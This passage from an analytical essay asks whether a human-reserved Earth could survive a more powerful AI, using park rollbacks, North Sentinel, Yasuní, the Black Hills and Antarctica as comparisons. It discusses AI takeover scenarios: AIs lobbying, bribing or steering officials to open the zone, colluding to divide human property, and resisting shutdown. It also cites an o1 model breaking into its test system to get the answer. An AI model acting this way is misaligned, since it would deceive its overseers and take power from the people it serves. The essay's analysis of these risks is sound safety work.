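A reserve that faces a 0.1 per cent risk of disappearing each year will more likely than not be gone within 1,000 years, though the risk over a human lifetime is small.

The Amazonian data give a rough idea of which row is realistic. Golden Kroner and colleagues' figures imply about 2,040 state-designated reserves there, of which governments abolished 32 between 1961 and 2017. If the average reserve had existed for 20 years, which is a guess, the yearly chance was about 0.08 per cent for abolition and about 1 per cent for any kind of rollback. These rates are crude because one law often affected many reserves, and they ignore reversals. Still, they suggest that 0.1 per cent is not too pessimistic for human governments.

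No constant risk above zero allows a reserve to last forever. If the risk changes from year to year, the chance of lasting forever is

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…

Provided abolition is never certain in any one year, the chance that the reserve lasts forever stays above zero only if the yearly risks h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + … add up to a finite number. If the risk starts at 0.1 per cent a year and falls steadily, halving every century, the risks add up to about 0.145 and the reserve has an 87 per cent chance of lasting forever.

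A reserve can be certain to be abolished eventually even if the yearly risk of abolition keeps falling. This is true if the risk is 1 per cent in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, because the sum of the risks grows without limit. But such a reserve would still have an 87 per cent chance of lasting a million years, which should be long enough for most people who want a permanent one. In practice, it matters more whether the risk falls quickly early on, and it isn't obvious that it does.

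### Does protection harden with age?

There are good reasons to expect a park's legal protection to become harder to reverse with age. A park gains visitors, hotels and staff who would fight to keep it, and after a few generations people may find it hard to imagine the place without the park. Bears Ears lost most of its area within a year of its creation, before much of this could happen. Yosemite's protection has mostly held since the early twentieth century.

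But some protected areas were cut long after they were created. Grand Staircase-Escalante, the neighbouring monument in Utah, went 21 years without a cut of this kind and then lost about half its area in 2017. Pidaung was more than 70 years old when Myanmar's government removed protection from most of it. People forget why their predecessors protected a place, and the resources inside can become more valuable, as uranium did when governments wanted more nuclear fuel.

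Even a clear finding that old reserves are safer would be hard to interpret, because the average risk can fall with age even if no reserve becomes safer. Suppose half of all reserves face a 2 per cent risk of rollback each year, the other half face a 0.1 per cent risk, and these risks never change. The average risk starts at 1.05 per cent. After a century, only 13 per cent of the vulnerable reserves are left, compared with 90 per cent of the safer ones, so the average risk among the survivors is about 0.34 per cent.

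A collection of reserves gets safer on average as it loses the vulnerable ones, but that kind of hardening would not help Earth, because there is only one. A single reserve gets safer only if something about it changes, such as how many people defend it or how many must agree to abolish it.

### How an AI could obtain a rollback

A superior optimizer doesn't need to break a rule if it can get the people in charge to change it. This can happen even if every machine obeys the law. Baum and Owe's genie would stay out of Earth's vicinity as long as it was instructed to, but if its makers redrew the boundary, it would obey the new instruction and enter. An obedient AI therefore doesn't protect against rollback unless it also refuses to lobby for one.

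Advanced AI could openly persuade people to change the rule. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Covert persuasion seems much weaker, at least so far. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla ran an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, without revealing that it was trying to change their minds. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single openly persuasive conversation.

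These results ease the fear that chatbots could turn a whole population against a reserve without anyone noticing, but they are less reassuring about rollback in general. A shift of one point can decide a close referendum. More importantly, an AI with a good offer has no reason to hide it, and open argument worked far better. Most rollbacks don't require a public majority anyway. A president shrank Bears Ears with one signature, so only he and his advisers had to be persuaded. Neither experiment tested persuasion on officials, who have staff to check arguments and opponents who will attack them for changing sides.

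Payment is another way to open up a reserved region, and it can be lawful. Fishing companies told the government what they wanted and got it. An AI that ran much of the economy could fund campaigns on a scale no fishing company could match, or offer every resident of a valley a fortune to move. It could also offer whole countries cheap energy or medicine in exchange for a strip of desert. Many of those deals would be good for the people who accepted them. But the buyer and seller in each deal would consider only one piece of the zone, so nobody would decide whether to give up all of it.

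The third route is advice from AI systems, which officials already use to summarize documents and compare options and will probably rely on more as the systems improve. An AI adviser whose goal was to open a reserve could sway officials without lying, by leaving the best alternative off the list or by describing the loss in hectares and the gain in lives. Moravec expected his robot companies to understand voters well enough to steer them. In *AI 2040*, people still control ordinary policy, presumably including land use, after the handover to AI. They could therefore vote to shrink the preserves on the recommendation of the AIs that would use the land.

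The yearly risk in the table reflects human politics, with its elections, lobbyists and crowded agendas. A patient agent that could draft a new proposal every day and learn from each refusal would raise that risk, although the limited number of votes a legislature can hold would restrict the increase.

The usual defence against rollback is to require more people to agree to it. Golden Kroner and colleagues recommend that decision-makers consider a rollback separately from other policies and get approval from several parties, including a level of government at least as high as the one that created the reserve. Without separate consideration, a rollback can pass as part of a broader law, as when Congress opened the Arctic refuge to drilling in a budget law. *Protected Areas Under Threat* cites research finding that public participation, secure land rights and access to the courts also make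 rollback less likely.

Suppose three bodies must approve a rollback and each has a 10 per cent chance of doing so in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all three approve it that year is 0.1 per cent. If all three take advice from the same AI, they may all approve or all refuse, and the chance could be as high as 10 per cent. Adding more bodies gives little extra protection unless they get their information from different sources.

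### When the people inside want the change

Some rollbacks are improvements. Governments have evicted people to create parks, and the database lists the return of their land as a rollback, under "land claims". It also lists the American rule on gathering plants, under "subsistence". About 1.7 per cent of events were part of plans to make a network of reserves work better. A rule that nobody could change would have prevented these improvements as well as the harmful cuts.

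The objection is stronger for a planet than for a park. People who dislike the rules of Yosemite can live elsewhere, but the inhabitants of a reserved Earth might have nowhere else to go. Their grandchildren may want to let machines in to cure a disease or build something nobody has thought of yet. Holding them to a promise they never made would be hard to defend, even if the people who made it had good reasons. It makes more sense to let them change the rule and try to ensure that the decision is really theirs.

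Bears Ears shows how difficult this is even without AI. When Trump signed the 2026 cut, he said that "they took the land from the people" and "we're giving it back" (ABC News, *Trump reduces size of 2 national monuments in Utah*, 2026). Utah's elected governor stood beside him. But the five tribes that had asked for the monument are also among the people, and they opposed the cut. According to their coalition, the Interior Department had promised to meet the Bears Ears Commission, through which the tribes helped manage the land, before considering any change to the boundary. Smith (2026), in *Bears Ears cuts also end first-of-its-kind tribal land commission*, reported that the coalition said the meeting never took place, and that the proclamation also abolished the commission. An AI seeking consent could likewise change who has a say before asking for it.

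Consent is engineered when the party seeking it produces it by means other than giving people good reasons. A change of opinion alone doesn't show that this has happened. Some of the people a chatbot moved by 21 points may have heard a sound argument for the first time, and it would be strange to call that manipulation.

One possible test borrows the method researchers use to measure the impact of reserves. Before a vote on opening the zone, an independent body would choose a few thousand people at random and keep them away from the AI and its advertising for a year. People the AI doesn't employ would give them the same facts everyone else hears and the best arguments on both sides. If the group rejected a plan that most other people supported, that would be evidence that the AI's influence, rather than the plan's merits, had produced the majority.

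The test has several weaknesses. The isolated group would talk to friends and family, so some of the AI's influence would still reach it. If scientists had come to depend on AI, the group might have no independent source of facts. An AI that knew about the test could also work slowly enough to influence the whole culture, including people who would later join the group. And the test wouldn't detect pressure from circumstances that the AI had helped create. If an AI supplied most of a region's medicine and then offered more in exchange for land, well-informed people might agree without anyone having misled them.

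A waiting period might do more good than any test of sincerity. An AI whose honest request is wrongly refused can ask again later. Granting a dishonest request may end the zone permanently, because a later vote can restore the boundary but can't make a more capable occupant leave. People inside the zone could therefore require two votes a generation apart and still be free to change their minds. They would probably want an exception for emergencies, since a generation is a long time to wait for a cure, but an AI seeking entry would then have every reason to call its request an emergency.

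## Who restrains the strongest party

A poacher may outgun the nearest ranger, but the ranger works for a state with police, courts and an army. When a park fails, as Jaci-Paraná did, the state usually has the power to remove the intruders but lacks the political will. In a region reserved from a more powerful AI, the weaker side would be guarding against the stronger. This difference is the main weakness of the analogy between parks and a reserved Earth. It makes the evidence from parks look too hopeful, because guards weaker than the intruders should do worse than the stronger guards who already lose ground.

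Better comparisons come from places that the strongest party had to stay out of. In some of them that party restrained itself, and in Antarctica several strong countries monitor one another. People live in most of these zones, and comparing their territories with parks does not imply that they are like wildlife. They are parties to the dispute, with rights to their land and to govern themselves.

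### North Sentinel Island

North Sentinel is a forested island about 10 kilometres wide in the Andaman Sea. The Indian government estimates that 50 people live there. Outsiders call them the Sentinelese and don't know what they call themselves.

*The Andaman and Nicobar Islands (Protection of Aboriginal Tribes) Regulation, 1956* (Andaman and Nicobar Gazette, 1956) let the territory's chief commissioner declare reserved areas and ban outsiders from entering without a pass. The penalty was up to a year in prison, a fine of 1,000 rupees, or both. A notice of April 1957 listed North Sentinel as a reserved area, up to its coastline, and the exclusion zone now reaches 5 kilometres out to sea. But the regulation also let the commissioner change the limits by another notice, so one official could both create a reserve and shrink it.

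Coast guards and police patrol the water around the island under a policy of "eyes on, hands off", according to Arab News' *Encroaching world threatens India’s last ‘uncontacted’ tribe* (2026), but some people get past them. The American missionary John Allen Chau did so in 2018, and the islanders shot him dead with arrows. In March 2025 another American, Mykhailo Polyakov, who hoped to become a YouTube star, landed for five minutes with a can of Diet Coke and a coconut. He faced up to five years in prison, according to The Boston Globe's *YouTuber is arrested after leaving Diet Coke on isolated tribe’s island*, but he served 25 days and paid a fine of about $161. Police arrested two fishermen in the surrounding waters in February 2026.

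These trespassers are an ordinary problem for a park, because India is far stronger than any of them. The islanders' arrows also help, since anyone who lands risks being killed. But arrows couldn't stop the Indian navy, so the island is safe from India because India chooses to stay away.

India has a good moral reason to stay away from the island. Survival International, which campaigns for Indigenous peoples, notes that diseases brought by outsiders helped cut the populations of the neighbouring Great Andamanese peoples by up to 99 per cent. India also gives up little by staying away, because the island has no known oil, ore or harbour that India wants.

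The 1957 notice also listed Great Nicobar, where the Shompen people live. The island is close to the shipping lanes of the Strait of Malacca, and in 2022 India approved a container port, an airport and a town there on about 166 square kilometres, roughly half of it tribal reserve. The two islands are not fully comparable, because Great Nicobar already had settlers from the mainland, but the value of the land probably explains much of the difference in treatment.

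Even a well-meaning strong party may decide to end the isolation. Anstice Justin, an anthropologist who joined official visits to North Sentinel between 1986 and 2004, now thinks carefully regulated meetings might help the islanders by warning them about intruders. Survival International answers that the islanders have made it clear they want no contact. The Indian government will decide, and the islanders will have no say beyond the refusal they have already shown by shooting arrows at visitors.

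### Oil beside the zone in Yasuní

The Tagaeri and Taromenane live in the forest of eastern Ecuador and avoid contact with outsiders. In 1999 the government created an "Intangible Zone" for them, partly inside Yasuní National Park, and permanently banned all extraction there. According to the official summary of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Caso Pueblos Indígenas Tagaeri y Taromenane vs. Ecuador* (2024), the decree allowed 20 days to fix the borders, but the government took until 2007. It then added a buffer 10 kilometres wide, where it banned commercial logging and mining concessions. The zone has covered 8,185 square kilometres since it was enlarged in 2019.

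The region is rich in oil. In 2007 Ecuador offered to leave the oil of three fields in the park underground if other countries helped make up for the lost income. It asked for $3.6 billion, received about $13 million, and gave up in 2013. That October the legislature declared drilling in the park to be in the national interest, but kept the ban inside the Intangible Zone.

Voters then tried twice to restrain the government. Common Dreams (2022), quoting Mongabay, reports that more than 67 per cent voted in 2018 to enlarge the zone and reduce drilling in the park. The decree that followed enlarged the zone but did nothing to reduce drilling, and it allowed oil platforms in the buffer. In August 2023, 58.95 per cent voted to leave the oil underground indefinitely in Block 43, which contains the three fields.

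In March 2025, the court announced its first judgment on peoples living in voluntary isolation. It accepted the zone and its buffer as a sound safeguard in principle, but found that Ecuador had taken too long to draw the borders, had approved drilling without considering sightings of isolated people nearby, and had failed to keep illegal loggers out. The state also knew that an attack was imminent in 2013 and did not prevent it. The attackers killed between 30 and 50 people.

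Nobody can consult people who refuse contact, so the court also treated their isolation as a refusal of consent, which the state must respect in any project that might affect them. This would close off some routes to legal rollback, because outsiders who may not approach the inhabitants can't persuade or pay them to change their minds.

A fixed border does not suit people who move with the seasons. Inside Climate News' *Landmark Ruling on Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples’ Rights Strikes at Oil Industry* reports several sightings of isolated people outside the zone. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *For the First Time, the I/A Court H.R. Rules on the Scope* (2025) describes an oil company that wanted to work in the Armadillo field, where there was evidence of isolated people. The company argued that it should be free to do so because the field lay outside both the zone and the buffer.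 The court ordered Ecuador to set up a commission to evaluate the zone.

It also ordered the government to carry out the 2023 vote, but progress has been slow. When the environmental group EDF wrote about the ruling, Ecuador had apparently closed only four of the block's 247 wells. In August 2026, *Bloque 43-ITT* (López, 2026) reported that Indigenous communities wanted faster dismantling, and La República's *Indígenas Waorani de Ecuador exigen cumplir con cierre de bloque petrolero* (2026) reported the same demand from the Waorani, the larger people to whom the isolated groups belong. The oil was still flowing in September, according to Amazon Watch's *Three Years After Ecuador’s Historic Yasuní Vote, the Oil Still Flows* (2026).

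Ecuador has succeeded in keeping the ban on drilling inside the zone for more than 25 years, but it has shown much less restraint just outside the zone, where there are wells.

### Gold in the Black Hills

In the Fort Laramie treaty of 1868, the United States set aside all of present-day South Dakota west of the Missouri River for the "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation" of the Lakota and related nations, whom it called the Sioux. The government promised to keep unauthorized outsiders away and agreed that no later sale of the land would be valid unless three quarters of their adult men signed it.

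The 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie was partly a peace settlement between parties that could hurt each other. The Lakota and their allies had fought the army for two years over a trail through their hunting grounds, and the army agreed to abandon its forts there. The reserved land also seemed to have little that settlers wanted.

In 1874 an army expedition under George Custer reported gold in the Black Hills, which are sacred to the Lakota. Miners rushed in, and soldiers at first turned some of them back. In 1875 the government tried to buy the hills and failed. That November President Grant decided to keep the order excluding miners but have the army stop enforcing it.

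War followed in 1876. After Custer's defeat at the Little Bighorn, Congress refused to supply the Sioux with any more food until they gave up the hills. Many of them depended on that food because the buffalo were disappearing. Commissioners collected signatures from only about a tenth of the adult men, but Congress took the land anyway in February 1877.

The Sioux nations could not take the claim to court until Congress passed a special law in 1920. In *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the government owed them compensation. The award was $17.1 million, the value of the land in 1877, plus 5 per cent annual interest, a total of about $105 million. The nations refused it because they want the land back, and the money has since grown to more than $1 billion.

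Under the deterrence model, this award would hardly have discouraged anyone, because it in effect let the taker force a sale at the land's old price and pay a century later.

Before the discovery of gold, the government had some reason to keep its promise. Afterwards it tried to buy the land, then stopped guarding the boundary, and finally used hunger and a new law to take the land. It finished less than three years after Custer's expedition. This was much faster than the clearing of Jaci-Paraná because the government that wanted the land was also responsible for guarding it.

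These cases are too few to establish a rule, but in all of them restraint was strongest where outsiders wanted least. They also suggest that a state's self-restraint depends on internal disagreement. In Ecuador voters opposed ministers, and in the United States judges ruled against Congress, though far too late. An AI that runs as a million copies of one system might have no such disagreement. If so, its restraint would depend entirely on its goals, including whatever slight kindness they contain.

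### Rivals on the ice

Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlapped. The treaty froze these claims without settling them. It also banned military bases and nuclear explosions. Each original member, and each later member that does substantial research there, can send inspectors to any station at any time. Antarctica has no police force, so a country that broke the rules would have to deal with the other members, some of which are about as strong as it is.

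Mining was the hardest issue. In 1988 the members agreed on a convention that would have allowed it under supervision, but Australia and France refused to ratify it and it never took effect. In 1991 the members adopted the Madrid Protocol, which bans all mineral activity except scientific research. This history matters for the idea of using rivals as guards, because the countries that now protect the continent had been ready to allow mining there together.

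The mining ban has no end date, although many people believe it expires in 2048. It only becomes slightly easier to change then. Until 2048, every country with a vote must agree to a change. Afterwards, any of them can call a conference, where a change needs a majority of all parties, including three quarters of the 26 countries that had a vote in 1991. Three quarters of the current voting members, including all 26, must then ratify the change before it takes effect. The ban must also stay until a binding set of mining rules is in force.

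If each of the 26 countries independently had a 90 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all would ratify would be about 6 per cent. But if a conference adopts a change and it has not taken effect within three years, any country may give notice and leave the protocol two years later.

Nobody has seriously challenged these rules, probably because the minerals are worth so little at present. Ice about 2 kilometres thick covers most of the continent, and mines elsewhere are far cheaper. Profits in the distant future are also worth less today. At a discount rate of 7 per cent a year, a profit of $10 billion fifty years from now is worth about $340 million today, before subtracting exploration costs.

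The strains are greater over resources that countries can already take. Boats catch krill, small crustaceans that whales and penguins eat, in the ocean around Antarctica. In 2024 the countries that manage the fishery failed to renew a rule that spread the catch over several areas, and in 2025 the season closed early because boats had reached the overall catch limit. China and Russia have repeatedly blocked new marine reserves there. Russia has also carried out seismic surveys that it calls scientific, though critics suspect it is looking for oil.

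Antarctica is good evidence that rivals can keep one another out of a place that none of them needs yet, but weaker evidence that they can do so in a place they all want. It also has no native population, so the Antarctic Treaty's members had no weaker party to protect and were protecting their own positions.

### Property rights as a boundary

Several writers hope that machines will respect a boundary for the same reason that companies respect a title deed. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes twelve futures from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In the one called "libertarian utopia", property rights allow humans, cyborgs, uploads (human minds running on computers) and superintelligences to live together in peace. In the book, Earth has machine zones, mixed zones and human-only zones. People keep machines out of the human-only zones by owning the land and refusing to sell it.

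This leaves open why a superintelligence would respect a deed held by somebody much weaker. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, offer an answer from game theory. They start with an AI whose goals conflict with human ones and a world without any law between the two sides. Each side can attack or hold back, with these payoffs:

| | Humans hold back | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI holds back | 3,000 each | AI 0, humans 5,000 |
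| AI attacks | AI 5,000, humans 0 | 1,000 each |

The AI and the humans each gain more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked.

A promise not to attack doesn't solve this, because if one side broke it, there might be no court left and nobody to sue. Salib and Goldstein propose many small contracts instead. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and an ordinary court could enforce the deal. The AI would also need the right to own what it earns and to sue anyone who damages it. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades the AI has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking, and killing the people it trades with would end that income.

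More trades can make up for discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, only if the discount per trade is very small. Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out and expect that including it would just require more trades, which is too optimistic. If each trade is worth a fraction *r* less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/*r*, which exceeds 5,000 only when *r* is below 0.06 per cent. That limit is equivalent to a discount of about 20 per cent a year with one trade a day, but less than 1 per cent a year with one a month. The discount also has to include any chance that the trading will stop, for example because people switch the AI off.

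Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that trust also matters, because mutual attack remains a stable outcome in their model even with contracts. If the whole series of trades is worth 6,000, an AI should trade only when it thinks the chance of a human attack is below one half.

How well this works against a stronger AI depends largely on how much a war would destroy. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war destroys 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 per cent of the original resources from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that. The last two rows below extend the example to stronger AIs.

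| Chance the AI wins | Share a war destroys | Least the AI would accept | Most humans could keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 99% | 20% | 79.2% | 20.8% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

In the second row the AI would almost certainly win, but people could keep up to a fifth of everything because the AI would lose that much by fighting. In the last row the AI would lose very little by fighting, so people could keep almost nothing. Salib and Goldstein accept this limit. They expect legal rights to help with moderately powerful AIs, but to make no difference to an AI that can win with trivial losses and has nothing to gain from trade.

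They suggest two ways to delay that point. The law could forbid AIs to increase their own abilities without human oversight. People could also build a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked, which would hurt the AI more than it would hurt people. This protects the zone by reducing what an attacker would gain, just as sawing off a rhino's horn reduces what a poacher would gain.

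Another problem is that a bargain reflects the balance of power when it is made. The United States agreed to the 1868 treaty when fighting the Lakota was expensive, and broke it after the balance shifted and the land became more valuable. An AI that keeps improving would have reason to reopen any division of resources, unless its gains from trade grew as well.

Trade between people and AI could continue for a long time. Even an AI that is better than people at every task might hire them if its own effort is more valuable elsewhere. If chips are its scarcest resource, it could pay people to maintain its servers and use the chips for other work. If energy is scarcest, the AI would do better to take the energy people use than to trade with them.

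The argument applies to groups that trade, however, and many proposed reserves would trade little. The Sentinelese sell nothing to India. *Sanctuary for Humans*, a forum post, proposes a sanctuary that shuts out everything except humans, which would give up most of the commerce that is supposed to make peace profitable. Its inhabitants would rely on the kind of promise that Salib and Goldstein consider too large for any court to enforce. They could own shares or land outside the sanctuary and trade from a distance, but their safety would then depend on property they could not guard.

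### A contract with several AIs

Sekatskaya (2026) argues in *Against Coercion* that training AIs under threat of modification or deletion teaches them to fake obedience until they can escape. She proposes replacing control with a "synthetic social contract" that gives qualifying AIs at least two rights. A right to continuity would make it a crime to delete a qualifying AI, and property rights would let the AI own its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and the computers it needs to exist. In return, AIs would pay taxes and answer for breaking the law.

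Sekatskaya's reason to expect peace among several AIs resembles the Antarctic arrangement. If one AI tried to seize everything, the others would lose too, so they would join humans in stopping it, and they could think as fast as it does. Moravec's police clauses rely on the same idea. Sekatskaya admits that the contract can't guarantee peace, and she leaves open how to count AIs that can copy themselves.

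Sekatskaya thinks the human ability to switch AIs off is the main reason they might attempt a takeover. Removing that threat would make an AI safer from people, but it would also weaken the humans' position and wouldn't make land, energy or metal any less useful to the AI. Salib and Goldstein would keep even an unreliable off-switch, because it keeps war risky for the AI. Sekatskaya would legally protect AIs from being switched off, and hopes that this security would make them less hostile. Which of them is right depends on whether an AI would attack mainly out of fear or mainly for gain, and the United States took the Black Hills for gain.

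Her other safeguard is that AIs would depend on people for power stations, chips and supply chains. This is plausible for a while, but she grants that robots might eventually do all that work.

### Could the strong agree at the expense of the weak?

Rivals who watch one another can divide a weak neighbour instead of fighting over it. Between 1772 and 1795 Prussia, Russia and Austria partitioned Poland until none of it was left, partly because each feared that the others would gain more. The balance of power between them did not protect Poland, and arguably made the partition easier to agree on.

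AIs could do the same with a reserved zone. Mutual policing works against an AI that threatens other AIs, but AIs that divided human property among themselves might not threaten one another. They might also make and enforce agreements more easily than governments do, especially if many are copies of one system. Salib and Goldstein themselves warn that easy coordination between copies could remove the incentive for peace, so they would deny AIs a right to reproduce.

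A common answer is that violating one party's property rights threatens everyone's. An AI that helped rob humans would set a precedent that owners keep their property only while they are strong. Newer models would soon surpass that AI and could then treat it the same way. Most societies don't confiscate the savings of people over eighty, who could hardly resist, partly because younger people expect to grow old themselves. Similar reasoning helps keep the peace in Antarctica, where a country that enforced its own territorial claim would encourage the other claimants to enforce theirs.

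The answer is partly persuasive, but American history counts against it. When the United States took the Black Hills, settlers didn't fear for their own farms, because they could clearly distinguish themselves from the people whose property was at risk. Many of them owned land that the government had taken from Indigenous nations, and their titles were secure under the same legal system that had failed the Lakota.

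The danger to human property therefore depends on how easily AIs could draw such a line. The line between humans and machines is much clearer than the one between generations of AI, which might be blurred because any model could find itself on the wrong side after the next upgrade. If people and AIs owned shares in the same companies and held land under the same deeds, a group of AIs would find it hard to take the human part without making the rest less secure. Human-only zones make this easier because they gather human property in one place and mark it on the map.

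## Would a superior optimizer spare a region because it is cheap?

If no court, rival or trading partner can restrain the strongest AI, people might still hope that it will leave Earth alone because Earth is so small. This hope is common among "effective accelerationists", who want AI development to go as fast as possible. Baum and Owe's compromise also relies on smallness. As an argument, it runs like this:

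1. The reserved region is a tiny share of what a superior optimizer could have.
2. An agent readily gives up a tiny share of what it could have.
3. So a superior optimizer would spare the region.

Residual siting protects land that nobody wants. The claim here is that the AI would spare a region it has a use for, because the loss would be so small.

### The billionaire and the $77

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts the first premise and disputes the second. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that enclosed the Sun in solar collectors would lose that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. The same fraction of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Yudkowsky argues that the small loss wouldn't by itself lead an AI to spare Earth, just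 as Arnault doesn't send a stranger $77 merely because he can afford it.

Arnault might well spend $77 on something he wanted, and Yudkowsky isn't accusing him of meanness. But his wanting it would explain the purchase much more than his wealth would. Even if he spent $77 apiece on random things until his money ran out, he would pay for fewer than three billion of them. There are far more possible things than that, so he would probably never pay for any particular one.

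The AI could also use both Earth and everything else. *Can the AI be satisfied*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, compares this to how people treat chimpanzees. Humans have plenty of other land, and many care about chimpanzees, but they still destroy chimpanzee habitat because they can use that land too.

An AI with modest wants might leave most of the sunlight alone, but Yudkowsky doubts that companies would stop at building one. He argues that if an AI escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would call it a failure and build another. He also expects training on hard problems to produce persistence. When OpenAI tested its o1 model on a hacking challenge, the target software had failed to start. The model got into the system that ran the test and started a new copy of the target with a command that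 revealed the answer.

A mind with many goals is also hard to satisfy, because any one of them may be open-ended. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of an AI that wants only to paint a car red, but then keeps using energy to make sure the car is red and nobody can ever repaint it. The example is a little far-fetched, since an AI might not care about tiny gains in certainty. But if there are many AIs, Earth is in danger if even one of them wants all the sunlight.

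Yudkowsky's reply refutes the argument as it stands. Premise 2 is true only for an agent that has some reason to give up the share, and the size of the Solar System isn't one. He says he is refuting only this step, so an AI might still have a different reason to give it up.

### Why comparative advantage does not protect land

One possible reason is payment. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. This is the law of comparative advantage, and Yudkowsky illustrates it with two invented countries:

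| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work and Sylvania needs 50. With trade, Freedonia can make 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania can make 45 hot dogs, and Freedonia can swap 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Both then get what they wanted, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

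This calculation assumes that Sylvania keeps its land. Trade saves Freedonia one hour. If Sylvania's fields would save it two, and conquest would take less than one hour, Freedonia does better by taking the fields. Yudkowsky points to the European settlement of America, where the labour of Native Americans was not necessarily worth more to the newcomers than the land they lived on.

His other example is the horse, which *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* discusses at length. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was no longer always worth the cost of feeding them. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, another forum post, accepts that there would always be some work that people should do to maximize total output, even if AI were much better at everything. But Ricardo's law does not guarantee that the wage for that work would be enough to live on.

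People could buy their sunlight from the AI only by turning it into something the AI values more than whatever it could make from the same light. This seems unlikely if the AI has better machines.

### What a trillionth of the Sun would buy

People who think an AI might spare humanity out of kindness often talk about it giving up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so a trillionth of its output is about 380 terawatts.

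| | Terawatts | Trillionths of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Energy that eight billion human bodies use | 0.8 | 0.002 |
| All the power people use today | 20 | 0.05 |
| A trillionth of the Sun's output | 380 | 1 |
| Sunlight that reaches Earth | 174,000 | About 450 |

The first row comes from Yudkowsky, who assumes 100 watts per person. He uses it to argue that an AI that cared about people wouldn't need a large Solar System to look after them.

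A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 475 times the power that human bodies use and 19 times the power that people use for all purposes. Growing food takes far more energy than the food contains, because crops store only about 1 per cent of the light that falls on them. Feeding everyone from indoor farms might take well over 100 terawatts, which is still less than a trillionth of the Sun's output.

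But 380 terawatts is only about 1/450 of the sunlight Earth receives. If Earth got only that much, it would cool until it radiated like a body at about 55 kelvin (−218 °C), cold enough to freeze most of the air. An AI that gave people a trillionth of the Sun could keep all of them alive, but only in sealed, heated shelters, and the forests and oceans would be gone.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Of the three ways to spare people that it compares, preserving Earth would take the most resources, keeping human bodies alive would take fewer, and keeping people only as uploads would take the fewest. Its guess is that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AIs' long-run resources, and uploads perhaps a trillionth. An AI with only a very slight wish to keep people alive might therefore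 boil the oceans and house everyone in a shelter.

A billionth of the Sun's output is about twice the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI with one star could therefore preserve the reserved zone by giving up a billionth of the star's output, but a trillionth would sustain only the zone's inhabitants. The proposals to reserve Earth require the larger amount.

### The price is highest at the start

Earth's share of the AI's resources depends on what else the AI has. If it had about 450 stars like the Sun, the sunlight reaching Earth would be a trillionth of their total light. If it had a galaxy of a hundred billion such stars, the share would be about 4.5 billionths of a trillionth. Reserving the whole Solar System, which may be necessary to keep harmful heat away from Earth, would still take only one star in a hundred billion, or ten trillionths of the total.

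At first, however, Earth is all the AI has, so the reserved region is close to 100 per cent of its resources. If Anyone Builds It describes humanity as at "ground zero". Even an AI that wanted only a few solar systems would have to start here, and the most direct way to reach other solar systems might make Earth uninhabitable.

A far-sighted AI would compare what it loses by sparing Earth with everything it expects to own later. On that view, the loss is mostly delay. Redwood Research thinks that keeping people alive would probably slow the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. A month's delay would hardly matter to an AI that plans for billions of years.

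Delay matters much more to an impatient AI. If an AI discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, a month's delay reduces the value of everything it will ever have by about 0.4 per cent, which is about four million times a billionth. Redwood Research adds that impatient AIs are less likely to attempt a takeover, because they would care less about distant rewards and be more willing to make deals with people.

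Even a patient AI can't count on owning a galaxy later if it is fighting other AIs. It may therefore destroy the region early, when sparing it would take a large share of the AI's resources, before it has gained enough for that share to be small.

Sparing a region would also take resources to guard against the people in it. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them may be easier than guarding against this. Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilization could make serious trouble from humans extremely unlikely using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter on the post estimates that several AI police officers for every person would take few resources compared with feeding that person. Both are probably right about a secure AI, but an AI that stations several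 robot officers per resident in a region has not left it alone.

### Slight kindness

Slight kindness towards weaker beings, which some writers call pseudokindness, would supply the reason missing from premise 2. Christiano thinks such kindness is fairly likely, and *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly nice* reprints much of his exchange with Soares on the subject.

Christiano argues from humans, the only example available, who care a little about what other creatures want, even creatures that can neither help nor harm them. He thinks humanity would devote well over a millionth of its resources to such creatures, so it would be surprising to be confident that AIs will be a million times less kind. He also expects minds to have many loosely connected preferences, and the more there are, the better the chance that at least a trillionth of them are kind.

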